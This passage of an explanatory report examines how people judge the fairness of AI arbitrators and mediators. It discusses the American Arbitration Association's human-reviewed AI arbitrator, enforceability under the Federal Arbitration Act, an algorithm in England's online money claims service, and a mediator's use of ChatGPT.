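A low rating for an AI arbitrator could also partly reflect a dislike of arbitration itself. An abstract in Public Citizen's *Study reports consumers find courts fairer than arbitration* describes three experiments in which people who imagined having a consumer dispute saw court as more just than arbitration, regardless of the outcome. Sela's design can separate reactions to software from reactions to arbitration because it includes a human arbitrator for comparison, which a study of software alone lacks.

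Finally, participants in 2026 may take "software" to mean a chatbot they use every day, which few of Sela's participants could have had in mind. Familiarity could make the label less alarming, or the label could remind them of a wrong answer that was worded confidently.

### AI arbitrators and mediators in use

The American Arbitration Association (AAA), which administers arbitrations in the United States, began offering an AI arbitrator on November 3, 2025. The arbitrator handles two-party construction disputes that can be decided on documents alone, according to the association's *AAA-ICDR® AI Arbitrator Now Available for Documents-Only Construction Cases* (2025). The association trained the system on more than 1,500 construction awards and refined it with advice from human arbitrators, according to Bloomberg Law's *American Arbitration Association Introduces AI Settlement Tool* (2025).

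The American Arbitration Association's AI Arbitrator does less than its name suggests. It evaluates the claims and drafts an award. A human arbitrator then reviews the analysis, revises it if necessary and issues the final, binding award, according to the association's *Your Questions Answered About the AAA AI Arbitrator*. The lawyer Dominic Sinnott notes that both parties must opt in to this process.

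*The Silicon Arbiter* (Evans, 2026) concludes that the Federal Arbitration Act, as currently written, does not allow enforcement of awards that AI generates without human involvement. The opposing argument is that the Act lets parties choose an AI arbitrator by contract. If Evans is right, a company that wins an award from a fully automated arbitrator could be unable to collect it.

The American Arbitration Association (2025) advertises that its AI arbitrator saves at least 35 percent in costs and 20 to 25 percent in time. It does not appear to have published ratings of how fair users find the arbitrator. There may be few users so far, since Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) mentioned only a first official case in March 2026.

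The AAA's system closely resembles the human-reviewed arrangement that Chen and colleagues tested in 2026. Their result suggests that people will find the AAA's system about as fair as ordinary arbitration whether the reviewer studies each draft or skims it. High fairness ratings would therefore be weak evidence of good review. Better evidence would be how often reviewers change the draft, how long they spend on it, and whether they catch errors planted as a test.

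In England and Wales, software makes the first decision in one narrow task. When a defendant in the online money claims service admits a debt but asks for time to pay, an algorithm sets the instalments, and a judge reconsiders them only if a dissatisfied party asks. The share of people who ask would be a rough measure of how well they accept a software decision, although some may not object because they are tired of the case or don't know they can. It would not measure how people react when software decides who is right, because these defendants have already admitted that they owe the money.

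Mediators have used AI more informally. The Program on Negotiation's *AI Mediation* describes a lease dispute in which the landlord wanted $550,000 and the guarantor refused to pay more than $120,000. When talks stalled, the mediator, Myer Sankary, asked ChatGPT what figure to propose, and it recommended $275,000. The parties' apparent skepticism about AI seems to have helped them break the impasse on their own. Software can evidently be useful in mediation even if the parties don't trust it, though one anecdote can't show how often.

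Data from systems like these could answer part of Sela's question. The AAA could ask its users about voice, neutrality and respect, and compare their answers with those of people in similar cases before a human arbitrator alone. It would have to compare winners with winners and losers with losers. The comparison still couldn't show how people judge software that decides by itself, because a human signs every award and parties who opt in are probably more comfortable with AI than those who decline. It also couldn't compare arbitration with mediation.

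A project at the University of Haifa may come closer. It plans laboratory experiments on automated dispute resolution, interviews with users, and analysis of real data from France, the Netherlands, the United States and Israel, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. If the data include platforms where the same kind of dispute can go to either mediation or a ruling, researchers could check whether real disputants also accept software more readily as a mediator.
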